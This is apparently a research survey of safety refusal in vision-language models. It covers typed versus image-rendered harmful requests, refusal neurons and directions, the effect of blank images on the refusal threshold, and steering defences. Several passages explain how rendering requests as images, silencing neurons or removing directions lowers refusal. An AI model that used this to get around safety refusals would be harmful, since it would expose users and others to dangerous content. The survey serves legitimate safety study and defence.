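*Through the LENS* (2026) reports a similar result for a LLaVA model that answers in text. In layer 8, steering visual tokens towards a concept found mainly in text worked almost as well as steering them towards one found mainly in images.

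Some differences between vectors have almost no effect on the output. When Shanbhag and colleagues patched early visual vectors into the last layers of Qwen2-VL-2B, the output barely changed (a KL divergence of 0.009). Any remaining distance between image and text tokens in those layers is therefore unlikely to affect the answer much.

A model can also contain information about an image that it doesn't use in its answer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine models on pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue banana. Probes could recover the visual information whether the model answered with the colour in the picture or the usual one. The researchers then ran each model on the blue banana but replaced its vectors in one layer with those from a picture of a yellow banana. Replacing the vectors at every position switched 60% to 84% of answers to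 the usual colour. Replacing only those at the text positions switched at most 2%, while replacing only those at the image positions had most or all of the full effect. At that layer, the colour information that determines the answer is therefore still mainly at the image positions.

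## Refusal of harmful requests shown as images

Several VLMs refuse a harmful request less often when it is in an image than when a user types it. The gap varies a lot between models, and a few recent ones refuse the image version at least as often as the typed one. Interventions inside ten models suggest that some of the same components produce refusals of both typed requests and harmful pictures. The evidence is much weaker that refusal occupies about five directions for text and at least fifty for images.

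### Refusal rates for the same requests

In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-CoT, a model that reasons before it answers, about 100 harmful instructions, both as typed text and as images of that text. The model gave unsafe answers to 55.6% of the typed instructions and 70.1% of those shown as images. With so few instructions, this difference is barely statistically significant. LLaVA-CoT also runs without its multimodal reasoning mode when it has no image, so the two conditions differ in more than how the instructions were presented.

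A typed warning widened the gap between typed instructions and instructions shown as images. When the researchers told LLaVA-CoT that the request was harmful and that it should refuse, unsafe answers fell to zero for typed instructions but only to 51.5% for those shown as images. With the warning, R1-OneVision gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of typed instructions and 39.2% of those shown as images. For MiMo-VL-7B-RL, the figures were 2.0% and 21.0%. Because the warning states that the request is harmful, a failure to notice the harm can't fully explain these answers.

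The researchers also tried five other typed instructions, including one to transcribe the image before judging the request. Even with the most effective wording for each model, LLaVA-CoT gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the requests shown as images and R1-OneVision to 22.9%. Turning the image into words helps a lot with lookups and arithmetic, but asking the models to do it didn't reliably restore refusal.

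Training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-CoT on about 4,000 examples, with refusals that the model had written under guidance. Its rate of unsafe answers on the benchmark of drawn instructions fell from 81.2% to 2.0%. It wrongly rejected 34.6% of harmless requests drawn as text, up from 25.2%, but it still accepted most of them, so it could evidently read the drawn requests and tell many harmful ones from harmless ones.

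Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, testing ten models on 472 harmful requests. They combined each request with eight image conditions and three typed queries. The image conditions were no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture, and the request itself drawn in plain type, in handwriting or as a poster. The typed query was the harmful request, an unrelated harmless request, or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image. GPT-4o judged whether each response was a refusal.

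Two of these 24 combinations are nearly a matched pair. One gives the harmful request as text, with no image. The other shows the request in plain lettering in an image and gives only the neutral instruction as text.

| Model | Refusals, typed | Refusals, drawn | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 78.8% | −11.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 72.3% | −13.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 95.1% | −1.9 |
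| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.6% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 100.0% | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 93.9% | −4.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 89.2% | −3.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | +5.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 61.7% | −17.5 |

Refusal rates fell by an average of 5.1 points when the request was shown as an image. Four models clearly refused less often, Gemma 4 31B clearly refused more often, and the other five differences are small enough to be due to chance. Native training doesn't predict the result, since Li and colleagues count both Gemma 4 and GLM-4.1V as native.

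The average may overstate the effect of images, because the researchers kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models had refused as plain text. Some of those refusals were probably borderline, and any change to the prompt would have turned a few of them into answers. The neutral instruction could have the opposite effect by raising the refusal rate for drawn requests. It describes the image as a scene of an activity, which doesn't fit an image of text and may confuse the models, and the judge counts a generic non-answer as a refusal.

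Developers' reports on leading models don't compare the same requests as text and as images. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives separate safety scores for text prompts and for prompts that combine text with an image. On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unsafe output for 94.5% of text prompts and 98.9% of prompts with images. On extremism, the figures were 96.2% and 97.5%. But OpenAI built the text set around cases its existing models had handled badly, so the higher scores with images don't show that the model is safer with images.

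OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the image tests. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports changes from the previous model (+0.10% for text safety and −0.33% for image safety) but not the underlying rates.

### Harmful pictures with a neutral request

If a harmful picture comes with a harmful typed request, the model could refuse because of either one. The neutral instruction removes this ambiguity because it is harmless and worded the same for every image. If a model refuses it with one picture and follows it with another, the picture must have caused the refusal.

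With this instruction, refusal rates for harmful pictures ranged from 10.4% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten models refused more often when the image contained the written request. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 57.8% of the pictures and 89.2% of the requests written in the image. Li and colleagues infer that refusal depends on how much harmful text the model can read in the image.

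But pictures are also more ambiguous than written requests. A picture of a person holding a knife, for example, could show cooking or an assault, and a response that lists the steps for chopping vegetables is harmless. GPT-4o may have missed such cases because the judging prompt contains the typed query and the response but not the picture. For the neutral instruction, the paper's tables include only harmful pictures and drawn requests. Refusal rates for harmless photographs with the same instruction would show how much of the refusal is a reaction to harm.

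When a harmful picture accompanied an unrelated, harmless typed request, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. Some of these refusals had nothing to do with harm, since Gemma 4 31B refused 17.4% of the time with a harmful picture and 19.2% with a harmless photograph. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends mainly on the typed query, although *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attaching even a blank image changes refusal.

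Shorter reasoning is one proposed cause of the accuracy gap, but it is unlikely to explain why models refuse harmful requests less often when they are shown as pictures. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of the harmful pictures, while its reasoning variant refused only 50.8%. On typed requests the two were almost equal, at 99.6% and 98.5%. Reasoning may lead the model to interpret the scene as harmless, but the experiment didn't test this.

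### Searching for refusal neurons

Li and colleagues then searched each model's language backbone for neurons that drive refusal. They use "neuron" for a single number within an MLP or in the output of an attention block, read at the last position of the prompt. The search has three steps:

1. **Probe.** The model responds to harmful and harmless prompts. In each layer, a linear probe learns to separate the activations for harmful prompts that the model refused from those for harmless prompts that it answered. This reduces about a million neurons to roughly 2,000 candidates, and the researchers test the top 500.
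2. **Patch.** On harmful prompts, the researchers replace one candidate's activation with its average over harmless prompts. They measure how much this lowers the probability that the response begins like a refusal. The candidate counts only if its effect stands out from those of 300 control neurons.
3. **Repeat.** To expose backup neurons, the researchers silence the neurons they have confirmed and search again, for up to three rounds.

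In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds for typed requests found 76, 22 and 7 neurons, so a single round would have missed more than a quarter of them.

The researchers label prompts by the model's response so that the probe will detect refusal and not just harmful subject matter. But they discard harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. In the remaining data, the model refused every harmful prompt and answered every harmless one, so the probe can't distinguish refusal from harm. The evidence that a neuron affects refusal comes from the patching step.

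The search found 48 to 130 neurons per model for typed requests. For harmful pictures with the neutral instruction, it found 0 to 9, even though it covered one more type of component. The table shows how many points refusal changed when the researchers silenced each set. The figures for typed requests are averages over all eight image conditions.

| Model | Text neurons | Image neurons | Typed request, text neurons silenced | Typed request, image neurons silenced | Harmful picture, text neurons silenced | Harmful picture, image neurons silenced |
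|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 1 | −72.0 | +6.4 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 4 | −87.0 | −0.8 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 3 | −11.1 | +1.1 | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 1 | −27.0 | +0.6 | −25.6 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 9 | −8.0 | −0.6 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 8 | −40.0 | −1.4 | −9.2 | +5.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 5 | −43.1 | +0.6 | −13.6 | −2.1 |
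| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 9 | −48.9 | −0.8 | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 123 | 0 | −26.7 | – | −26.4 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 0 | −65.0 | – | +0.2 | – |

Silencing the text neurons lowered refusal of typed requests by 43 points on average and refusal of harmful pictures by 20. In four models, the effect on pictures was about as large as on typed requests, or larger. General damage to the models is unlikely to explain this, because accuracy on the text exam MMLU changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

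Some of the components that produce a refusal therefore seem to handle both text and images. This fits the results of Nikankin and colleagues, who swapped circuits between the two and found that the parts that produce the answer were interchangeable.

Li and colleagues call the text neurons the dominant refusal pathway, but silencing them left about half of the refusals of typed requests and 70% of the refusals of pictures. The comparison with image neurons is also uneven, because it involves up to 130 text neurons and at most 9 image neurons. Silencing equal numbers of the highest-ranked candidates for text and images would be fairer.

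The search may also miss neurons that detect harm in pictures, because it reads activations only at the last position. It would miss, for example, a neuron that responds to a weapon only at the visual tokens covering it. The search found no such neurons in GLM-4.1V, but this result means little because the model refused only 5.7% of the pictures used in the search. The result for Gemma 4 31B is more informative, because the search found none there either, even though the model refused more than 90% of the pictures.

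Silencing the image neurons lowered refusal on pictures from the collection used to find them, but this effect mostly did not carry over to new pictures. Across the eight models with image neurons, refusal fell by 2.8 to 40.0 points on held-out pictures from that collection, but changed by between −6.3 and +3.7 points on new ones. The largest drop came from silencing a single neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no effect on new pictures. The effect of the text neurons carried over better. Silencing them lowered refusal by 9 to 33 points on held-out requests and by 2 to 21 points on requests from a different dataset.

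A narrow choice of pictures may explain the poor transfer. One dataset, BeaverTails-V, supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures in the search. Li and colleagues suspect that the image neurons respond to visual features common in the search collection rather than to harm itself, and recommend using more varied pictures.

They also warn that silencing neurons may change only how a model phrases a refusal, so that it stops writing "I'm sorry" but still withholds the harmful content. To check this, they compared the fall in refusals as judged by GPT-4o with the fall in stock refusal phrases. When they silenced Gemma 4 31B's text neurons on requests from the different dataset, the use of refusal phrases fell by 23.5 points, but refusals as judged by GPT-4o fell by only 2.0 points.

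On the 472 typed requests, the ratio of the two falls ranged from 0.09 for Qwen3.5-9B to 1.88 for GLM-4.1V. Li and colleagues count eight of the ten models as showing a change in the decision, but the eight include Qwen3-VL-32B, whose ratio was 0.37. The search is biased towards neurons that affect phrasing, because the patching step scores only the first token of the response. But the results in the table use GPT-4o's judgements, so a change in stock phrases alone shouldn't affect them.

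### Five directions for text and fifty for images

The simplest way to estimate a refusal direction, along which refused and answered requests differ, is to subtract the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Li and colleagues cite Arditi and colleagues (2024), who traced refusal in text-only language models to a single direction. However, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, found that a direction can separate harmful from harmless combinations of pictures and text almost perfectly without controlling whether the model refuses.

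To compare text with images, Li and colleagues found the directions that best separate harmful from harmless inputs in one layer. They removed increasing numbers of these directions and counted refusal phrases. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, in percentage points, and compares it with the change after removing the same number of random directions.

| Directions removed | Text | Random, text | Images | Random, images | Images minus random |
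|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

Removing five directions lowered refusal by only 5 points, and removing 100 lowered it by only 7. The researchers conclude from this early plateau that about five directions capture text refusal. But the method may have missed most of what controls text refusal, since silencing the text neurons in the same model lowered refusal of held-out requests by 21 points.

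The evidence for the text claim is stronger in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Removing five text directions lowered its refusal rate by 48 points, and removing fifty lowered it by 52. But the model refused too few harmful images to allow a comparison between text and images.

The claim that image refusal needs at least fifty directions is also doubtful for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Li and colleagues point out that the effect of removing directions, beyond that of removing random ones, grows from 22 points with five directions to 28 with fifty. But it is already 25 points with one direction. One important direction, plus general damage from removing many others, therefore explains the results about as well as fifty important directions do.

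Going from five to fifty directions increased the image effect in the other three models with measurable results for images: from 7 to 42 points in Qwen3-VL-2B, from 4 to 19 in Qwen3-VL-8B and from 13 to 22 in Qwen3-VL-32B. The paper has no results for random directions in these models. The increase in Qwen3-VL-2B is probably too large to come from general damage alone, since the effect of random directions in Qwen2.5-VL grew by only 14 points. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the text effect grew from 3 to 8 points, a larger proportional increase than in the image effect.

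Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the dimensions specific to refusal from the general complexity of visual information. Repeating the test with a harmless distinction, such as indoor versus outdoor scenes, would help. If that distinction also required fifty directions for images and five for text, the difference would be weak evidence about refusal.

### Representation distance as a rival explanation

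*VLM-GUARD* (2025) proposes that representation distance weakens refusal because adding an image blurs the distinction the language model learned from text between harmful and harmless requests. The evidence comes from one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which gave unsafe answers to 15% of 100 harmful typed requests and to 34% of the same requests when a blank image was added. In a two-dimensional plot of the model's activations, harmful and harmless requests were largely separate without the image but overlapped when it was added.

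The model may still distinguish harmful from harmless requests even if they overlap in the plot. The plot shows only the two directions along which the vectors vary most, and the requests could differ clearly along one of the thousands of others. Distance alone can't blur the distinction either, since adding the same offset to every vector leaves the differences between requests unchanged.

An image can blur the distinction between harmful and harmless requests only if it affects the two differently. A constant offset could still change whether the model refuses, by moving all requests closer to or further from the refusal threshold.

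The paper also introduces a defence built from pairs of harmful and harmless typed queries. The researchers subtract the model's vectors within each pair and use singular value decomposition to find the main directions of difference. If a new request falls on the harmful side of the first direction, the defence strengthens the request's components along these directions, which makes refusal more likely. With a blank image, unsafe answers fell from 34% to 6%. On another set of harmful requests, which required the model to combine a picture with text, they fell from 72% to 6%.

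This success does not rule out blurring, because all three test sets contain only harmful requests. The defence relies on a direction learned from typed queries, which must still flag harmful requests when an image is present, but a check that flagged every request would have done just as well. Testing the defence on harmless requests with images would show whether the model's vectors still separate them from harmful ones.

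Researchers could also test whether the problem is blurring or a failure to activate the shared refusal components. They could train a probe on activations near the answer to tell harmful requests shown as images from harmless ones. If even this probe did badly, the distinction would probably be blurred. If it did well on requests that the model wrongly answered, the model would have detected the harm without acting on it. Recognition may still be part of the problem, since *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) cites evidence of a persistent gap between VLMs' ability to identify unsafe concepts in text and in images.

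Researchers could also subtract the average offset between image and text vectors from the vectors of drawn requests that the model answers but would refuse if typed. If the model then refused more often than it did after shifts of the same size in random directions, the distance between image and text vectors would be a likely cause of the missed refusals, though not necessarily through blurring. Copying the text neurons' activations from the typed version would be less informative. Blurring in earlier layers would also weaken the signal that reaches those neurons, so copying their activations would probably restore refusal under either explanation.

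The results for drawn text and pictures are some evidence against the distance account. Both enter the backbone as visual tokens, yet all ten models in Li and colleagues' study refused drawn requests more often than harmful pictures. If distance is the cause, drawn requests should lie closer to typed text than harmful pictures do, which researchers could measure directly. They could also test harmless requests, because blurring should make models refuse more of them by mistake, while a weaker harm signal should mainly reduce refusals of harmful ones.

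## How attaching any image, even a blank one, changes refusal

Adding a blank white image to a typed request can change whether a VLM refuses it. The image makes some models more likely to refuse both harmless and harmful requests, and others less likely. Because the image is blank, the model can't be misreading its content or recognising it too late, which are two of the main explanations for the image-text gap. The image seems to move the model's refusal threshold, which is how harmful a request must seem before the model refuses it. Experiments on the internals of a few models show part of how this happens, but nobody has yet explained why the direction differs between models.

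### Sensitivity and threshold

A model that starts refusing more harmful requests may have become better at telling them apart from harmless ones, or it may simply refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two by looking at both kinds of request together. It treats every request as having a harm score. The scores of harmless requests form a bell curve, the scores of harmful requests form a second curve of the same width further up the scale, and the model refuses whatever scores above its threshold. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones, then

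$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big].$$

The function *z* converts a percentage into a distance on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The threshold, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between them, and a lower *c* means the model refuses more.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used this method on 13 models given only text. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's request. The average threshold was 0.55 under prompts that favoured direct answers and 0.30 under prompts that favoured refusal, and it moved in the same direction in every model. Sensitivity changed less, and less consistently.

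In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how adding a blank image affects refusals in 17 open VLMs. They ran five of the models with reasoning both off and on, making 22 settings in total. In each setting, they used 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky, such as how to create an online persona for a harmless prank, and 655 harmful ones. None of the requests mentions an image. They sent every request both alone and with a white image of 1024 × 768 pixels, and had another model judge which responses were refusals.

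Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of the harmless requests without the image and 74.1% with it. For harmful requests, the rates were 90.1% and 96.8%. The calculation for text alone is

$$d' = 1.287 - (-0.253) = 1.54, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.287 - 0.253) = -0.52,$$

and with the blank image it is

$$d' = 1.852 - 0.646 = 1.21, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.852 + 0.646) = -1.25.$$

The threshold therefore moved by about 0.73 towards refusal, and sensitivity fell by about a third of a point. (The published sensitivity is 1.53, because the researchers add a small correction for rates near 0% or 100%.)

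Most of the change comes from the shift in the threshold. If only the threshold had moved, the model would have refused about 68% of the harmless requests and 98% of the harmful ones. If only sensitivity had fallen, refusals would have risen to 47% for harmless requests and dropped to 87% for harmful ones.

### Stricter in some models, looser in others

The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making it stricter in 10 and looser in 7. The table shows half of the 22 settings, and positive values mean a shift towards refusal.

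| Setting | Threshold shift | Change in sensitivity | Harmful requests, refusals without → with image | Harmless requests, refusals without → with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | +0.76 | −0.14 | 71.0% → 89.2% | 5.8% → 23.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.73 | −0.34 | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.69 | +0.02 | 76.9% → 92.5% | 4.5% → 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.52 | −0.47 | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% |
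| LLaVA-1.5-7B Mixed | +0.48 | +0.14 | 87.2% → 95.4% | 56.8% → 71.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +0.09 | +0.08 | 97.1% → 97.9% | 40.6% → 42.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −0.11 (not clear) | +0.09 | 99.2% → 99.1% | 87.4% → 83.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | −0.29 | −0.75 | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −0.54 | +0.11 | 97.5% → 93.4% | 50.8% → 27.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B Clean | −0.85 | +0.01 | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% |
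| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | −0.95 | +0.36 | 90.7% → 71.0% | 22.9% → 3.0% |

These effects are large, with an average size of 0.42 across all 22 settings. For comparison, Gupta and Tanwisuth found a difference of 0.25 between prompts favouring answers and prompts favouring refusal, although the two studies used different models and requests.

The result doesn't depend on the assumption of two equal bell curves. In all 14 settings where refusals changed clearly for both harmless and harmful requests, they changed in the same direction. A second judge model produced almost the same shifts. Neither judge checked whether the answers to harmful requests contained anything dangerous, so a fall in refusals does not necessarily mean an equal rise in harm.

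Sensitivity showed no clear change in 11 settings, fell in eight and rose in three. This is evidence against *VLM-GUARD*'s idea that an image weakens refusal by blurring the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The Clean version of LLaVA-1.5 refused less than half as many harmful requests when given a blank image, but its sensitivity hardly changed. An offset that moves all requests away from the threshold would produce this pattern. An image with harmful content might still blur the distinction.

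Pixtral-12B is an exception. Its refusal rate fell from 48.2% to 23.8% on harmful requests but rose from 3.6% to 4.2% on harmless ones, or about 55 refusals out of 1,319. If only its threshold had moved, the rate on harmless requests would have fallen to about 0.7%, or 9 refusals. Its main change is therefore a loss of sensitivity, although Zhang and colleagues count it among the looser settings.

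Neither a model's family nor its use of reasoning predicts whether attaching an image makes it stricter or looser. The ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter, and its Thinking version became looser by about the same amount. Switching on reasoning in InternVL3.5-8B changed the shift from −0.26 to +0.15, but Kimi-VL became stricter and MiMo-VL became looser whether or not reasoning was on.

### Photographs, image size and filler text

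To test whether the effect depended on the image being blank, the researchers replaced the white canvas with one everyday photograph, and then with 20 photographs in rotation. The shifts in refusal from the blank image correlated at 0.97 with those from the single photograph and at 0.93 with those from the 20 photographs. There were a few large differences. For example, Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct shifted by +0.64 with the blank image but only +0.12 with the varied photographs.

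The size and number of images mattered less than their presence. The researchers tried smaller, larger and multiple blank images in 17 settings, 15 of which had shown a clear shift. In those 15, every variant moved the threshold in the same direction as the standard image had. The smallest image gave at least 77% of the standard image's shift in 11 of the 12 settings that allowed a smaller one. In the Qwen3-VL models, the smallest image used 194 visual tokens, compared with 770 for the standard image.

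An image also makes the prompt longer, so the researchers placed neutral filler text with the same number of tokens before the request. In 11 of the 15 settings, the filler's effect was either much smaller than the image's or in the opposite direction. In the other four, the filler moved the threshold about as far as the image did, or further. For example, Gemma 3 12B's threshold shifted by +0.85 with filler and +0.65 with the image.

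Position may explain part of that result, since the image came after the request in most models. When the filler also came after the request, the image had a clearly larger effect than the filler in 10 of 12 settings, including Gemma 3. The exceptions were MiMo-VL without reasoning and InternVL3.5-8B with reasoning. Added length remains a possible cause in those two settings and in two others that had small shifts and lacked the full set of controls.

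### How the image reaches the decision

With a causal mask, an image placed after the request can't affect the vectors at the request's positions. The image came last in 19 settings, and the threshold still moved clearly in 14 of them. Refusals can therefore change even when the vectors at the request's positions don't. The model could still judge the request's harm differently at the final positions, but Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether it does.

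In the next test, on five models, the researchers left the image in the prompt but, at every layer, stopped all later positions from attending to it.

| Model and requests | Refusals, text only | With blank image | With blank image, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL, harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean, harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed, harmless | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
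| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Kimi-VL, harmless | 10% | 26% | 17% |

Blocking attention to the image removed the whole effect in MiMo-VL and part of it in Qwen3-VL-8B and both LLaVA models. The result for Kimi-VL, from only 100 requests, could be chance. On harmless requests, MiMo-VL refused about 10 percentage points more often with blocked attention than with text alone. The image's content can't cause that difference, because no later token could attend to it. The cause might be the block itself, or the image still shifting the positions of later tokens. In Qwen3-VL-8B, blocking attention in any third of the first 27 layers lowered refusals by 10 to 15 points, and blocking it in the last nine layers made no clear difference.

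The researchers then tested whether the image shifted the vectors at the last position of the prompt along a refusal direction derived from text. They used requests without images to estimate how refusal depends on a request's place along this direction, then predicted how much the image would change refusal of harmless requests. The predicted change was 56% of the observed change in Qwen3-VL-8B and 81% in LLaVA Clean. For MiMo-VL, it had the right sign but was about twice the observed change. In Kimi-VL and LLaVA Mixed, the image barely moved the vectors along this direction, even though refusals rose by 19 and 15 points, respectively.

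The researchers ran the last and most direct test only on Qwen3-VL-8B, using 100 harmless requests. They measured the average change that a blank image makes to the vector at the last position in layer 18 of 36. Adding that change to requests without an image raised refusals from 44 to 65, and subtracting it from requests with an image lowered them from 81 to 64. Random vectors of the same size changed refusals by at most five. The change at this one position therefore accounts for about half of the image's effect. This is good causal evidence, but only for one model that refuses more when an image is attached. Nobody has tested both adding and subtracting the change in a model that refuses less.

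### The disagreement over the text query

Li and colleagues concluded from their ten models that refusal depends mainly on the typed query, not the image. Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of requests. Li and colleagues kept only harmful requests that most of the models already refused as plain text, which left little room for refusals to rise. A threshold shift of 0.5 towards refusal raises a model's refusal rate from 50% to 69%, but from 97% to only 99%. The models refused at most 6.1% of the harmless queries as text, which left little room for refusals to fall.

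Averaging over models hides the effect further. In Li and colleagues' data, the ten models refused an average of 92.6% of the harmful requests with no image and 92.5% with a blank one. But Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate rose from 85.6% to 95.6%, while GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's fell from 79.2% to 71.8% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 90.7% to 85.2%. Li and colleagues suggested that visual tokens make Qwen3-VL-2B stricter.

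Five models appear in both studies. The table shows how many points a blank image added to their refusal rates.

| Model | Harmful requests, Li and colleagues | Harmful requests, Zhang and colleagues | Harmless requests, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +10.0 | +6.7 | +34.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.5 | +1.6 | +27.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.8 | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −1.1 | −5.8 | −3.7 |
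| Qwen3.5-9B | −1.3 | −0.1 | −3.5 |

The measurements agree fairly well where they overlap. The 27-point rise in Qwen3-VL-8B appears only with harmless requests that sound risky, which Li and colleagues didn't use.

The text still affects refusal more than the image does. In all 22 of Zhang and colleagues' settings, the difference in refusals between harmful and harmless requests was larger than any change caused by the blank image. Li and colleagues are therefore right that refusal depends mainly on the query, but wrong to treat the image as unimportant.

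Moving a typed request into an image changes both where the request is and whether there is an image at all, so a fairer baseline is the typed request with a blank image attached. Against that baseline, Gemma 4 31B's apparent 5-point gain in refusals from drawn requests shrinks to 1.3 points, and GLM-4.1V's loss shrinks from 17.5 points to 10.1. Qwen3-VL-2B's loss grows from 13.3 points to 23.3, because attaching an image raises its refusals, which had offset part of the loss.

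### Refusal directions from text

If an image moves activations along the direction that a model uses to refuse typed requests, that could explain the stricter models. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found that such directions do carry over to images. They calculated each direction from typed requests alone, then asked Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3.5-8B to caption safe and unsafe pictures while amplifying whatever part of the activation *h* lay along the direction *r* (scaled to length 1):

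$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(h\cdot r)\,r.$$

In most layers, amplifying the refusal component made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, even though the refusal direction came from text. But the models also refused many safe pictures, up to 96.4% of them at one layer of Gemma 3. Safe and unsafe pictures both lay towards the refusal side, so amplification pushed both towards refusal.

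The researchers' remedy, called MARS, first subtracts the average activation for images of random colours. After this step, the activations for unsafe pictures lie towards refusal and those for safe pictures towards acceptance. MARS then strengthens the refusal component only where it is positive. With MARS, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.5% of unsafe pictures, up from 14.2%, while its refusals of safe pictures rose only from 0.1% to 2.2%. Another model, Molmo2 8B, refused 7.3% of safe pictures with the subtraction and 99.2% without it.

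This offset is consistent with the results for Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3, which a blank image makes stricter, although Zhang and colleagues tested the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, not the 4-billion one. It is not consistent with the result for InternVL3.5-8B, which a blank image makes less strict when the model answers without reasoning. Without steering, all the models refused less than 1% of the safe pictures, so the offset alone doesn't cause refusal when a request is plainly harmless, though it might when a request is borderline. The offset may also come partly from the captioning request, because D'Incà and colleagues compared requests to caption pictures against quite different typed requests.

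Zhang and colleagues avoided the second problem by comparing the same request with and without an image. Of the three stricter models whose internals they examined, only Qwen3-VL-8B moved along its text-derived direction. The offset is therefore well supported as a partial cause in that model but unconfirmed in the other two.

### What could make a model looser

An image can also push activations the other way, towards those of harmless typed requests. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found this in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B by comparing requests that included an image with text versions that had a written caption instead. Even a blank image had this effect to some extent. A classifier trained on the text versions labelled about 70% of the harmful requests with images as safe. Removing only the part of the shift that pointed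 towards harmless requests lowered LLaVA's rate of harmful answers to one set of drawn requests from 69.3% to 39.7%, so the shift probably contributes to the lost refusals.

Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar shift in Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. At three depths in each model, harmless images and images designed to defeat refusal moved the activations in similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.99). These directions partly matched the direction from refusal to compliance in text, with an average similarity of 0.35. But the study used only requests that the models had refused as text, which makes a shift towards compliance easier to find than one towards refusal.

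These results suggest that any image adds an offset, towards refusal in some models and towards compliance in others. The difference most likely comes from training. An adapted model's language backbone usually learned to refuse from typed requests, so an image makes the input unlike those it learned from. Later safety training with images can teach the model to refuse when an image is present.

The two LLaVA-1.5 models provide the best evidence for this. The Mixed version had safety training with images from the VLGuard dataset (unrelated to the VLM-GUARD defence), and the Clean version did not. A blank image shifted the threshold by +0.48 in the Mixed version and −0.85 in the Clean one. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported that, on one set of harmful requests, the original LLaVA-1.5-7B gave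 unsafe answers 1.9% of the time with text alone and 56.9% with a blank image. The Mixed version gave none with a blank image. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that models with this kind of training often refuse even safe requests that include images.

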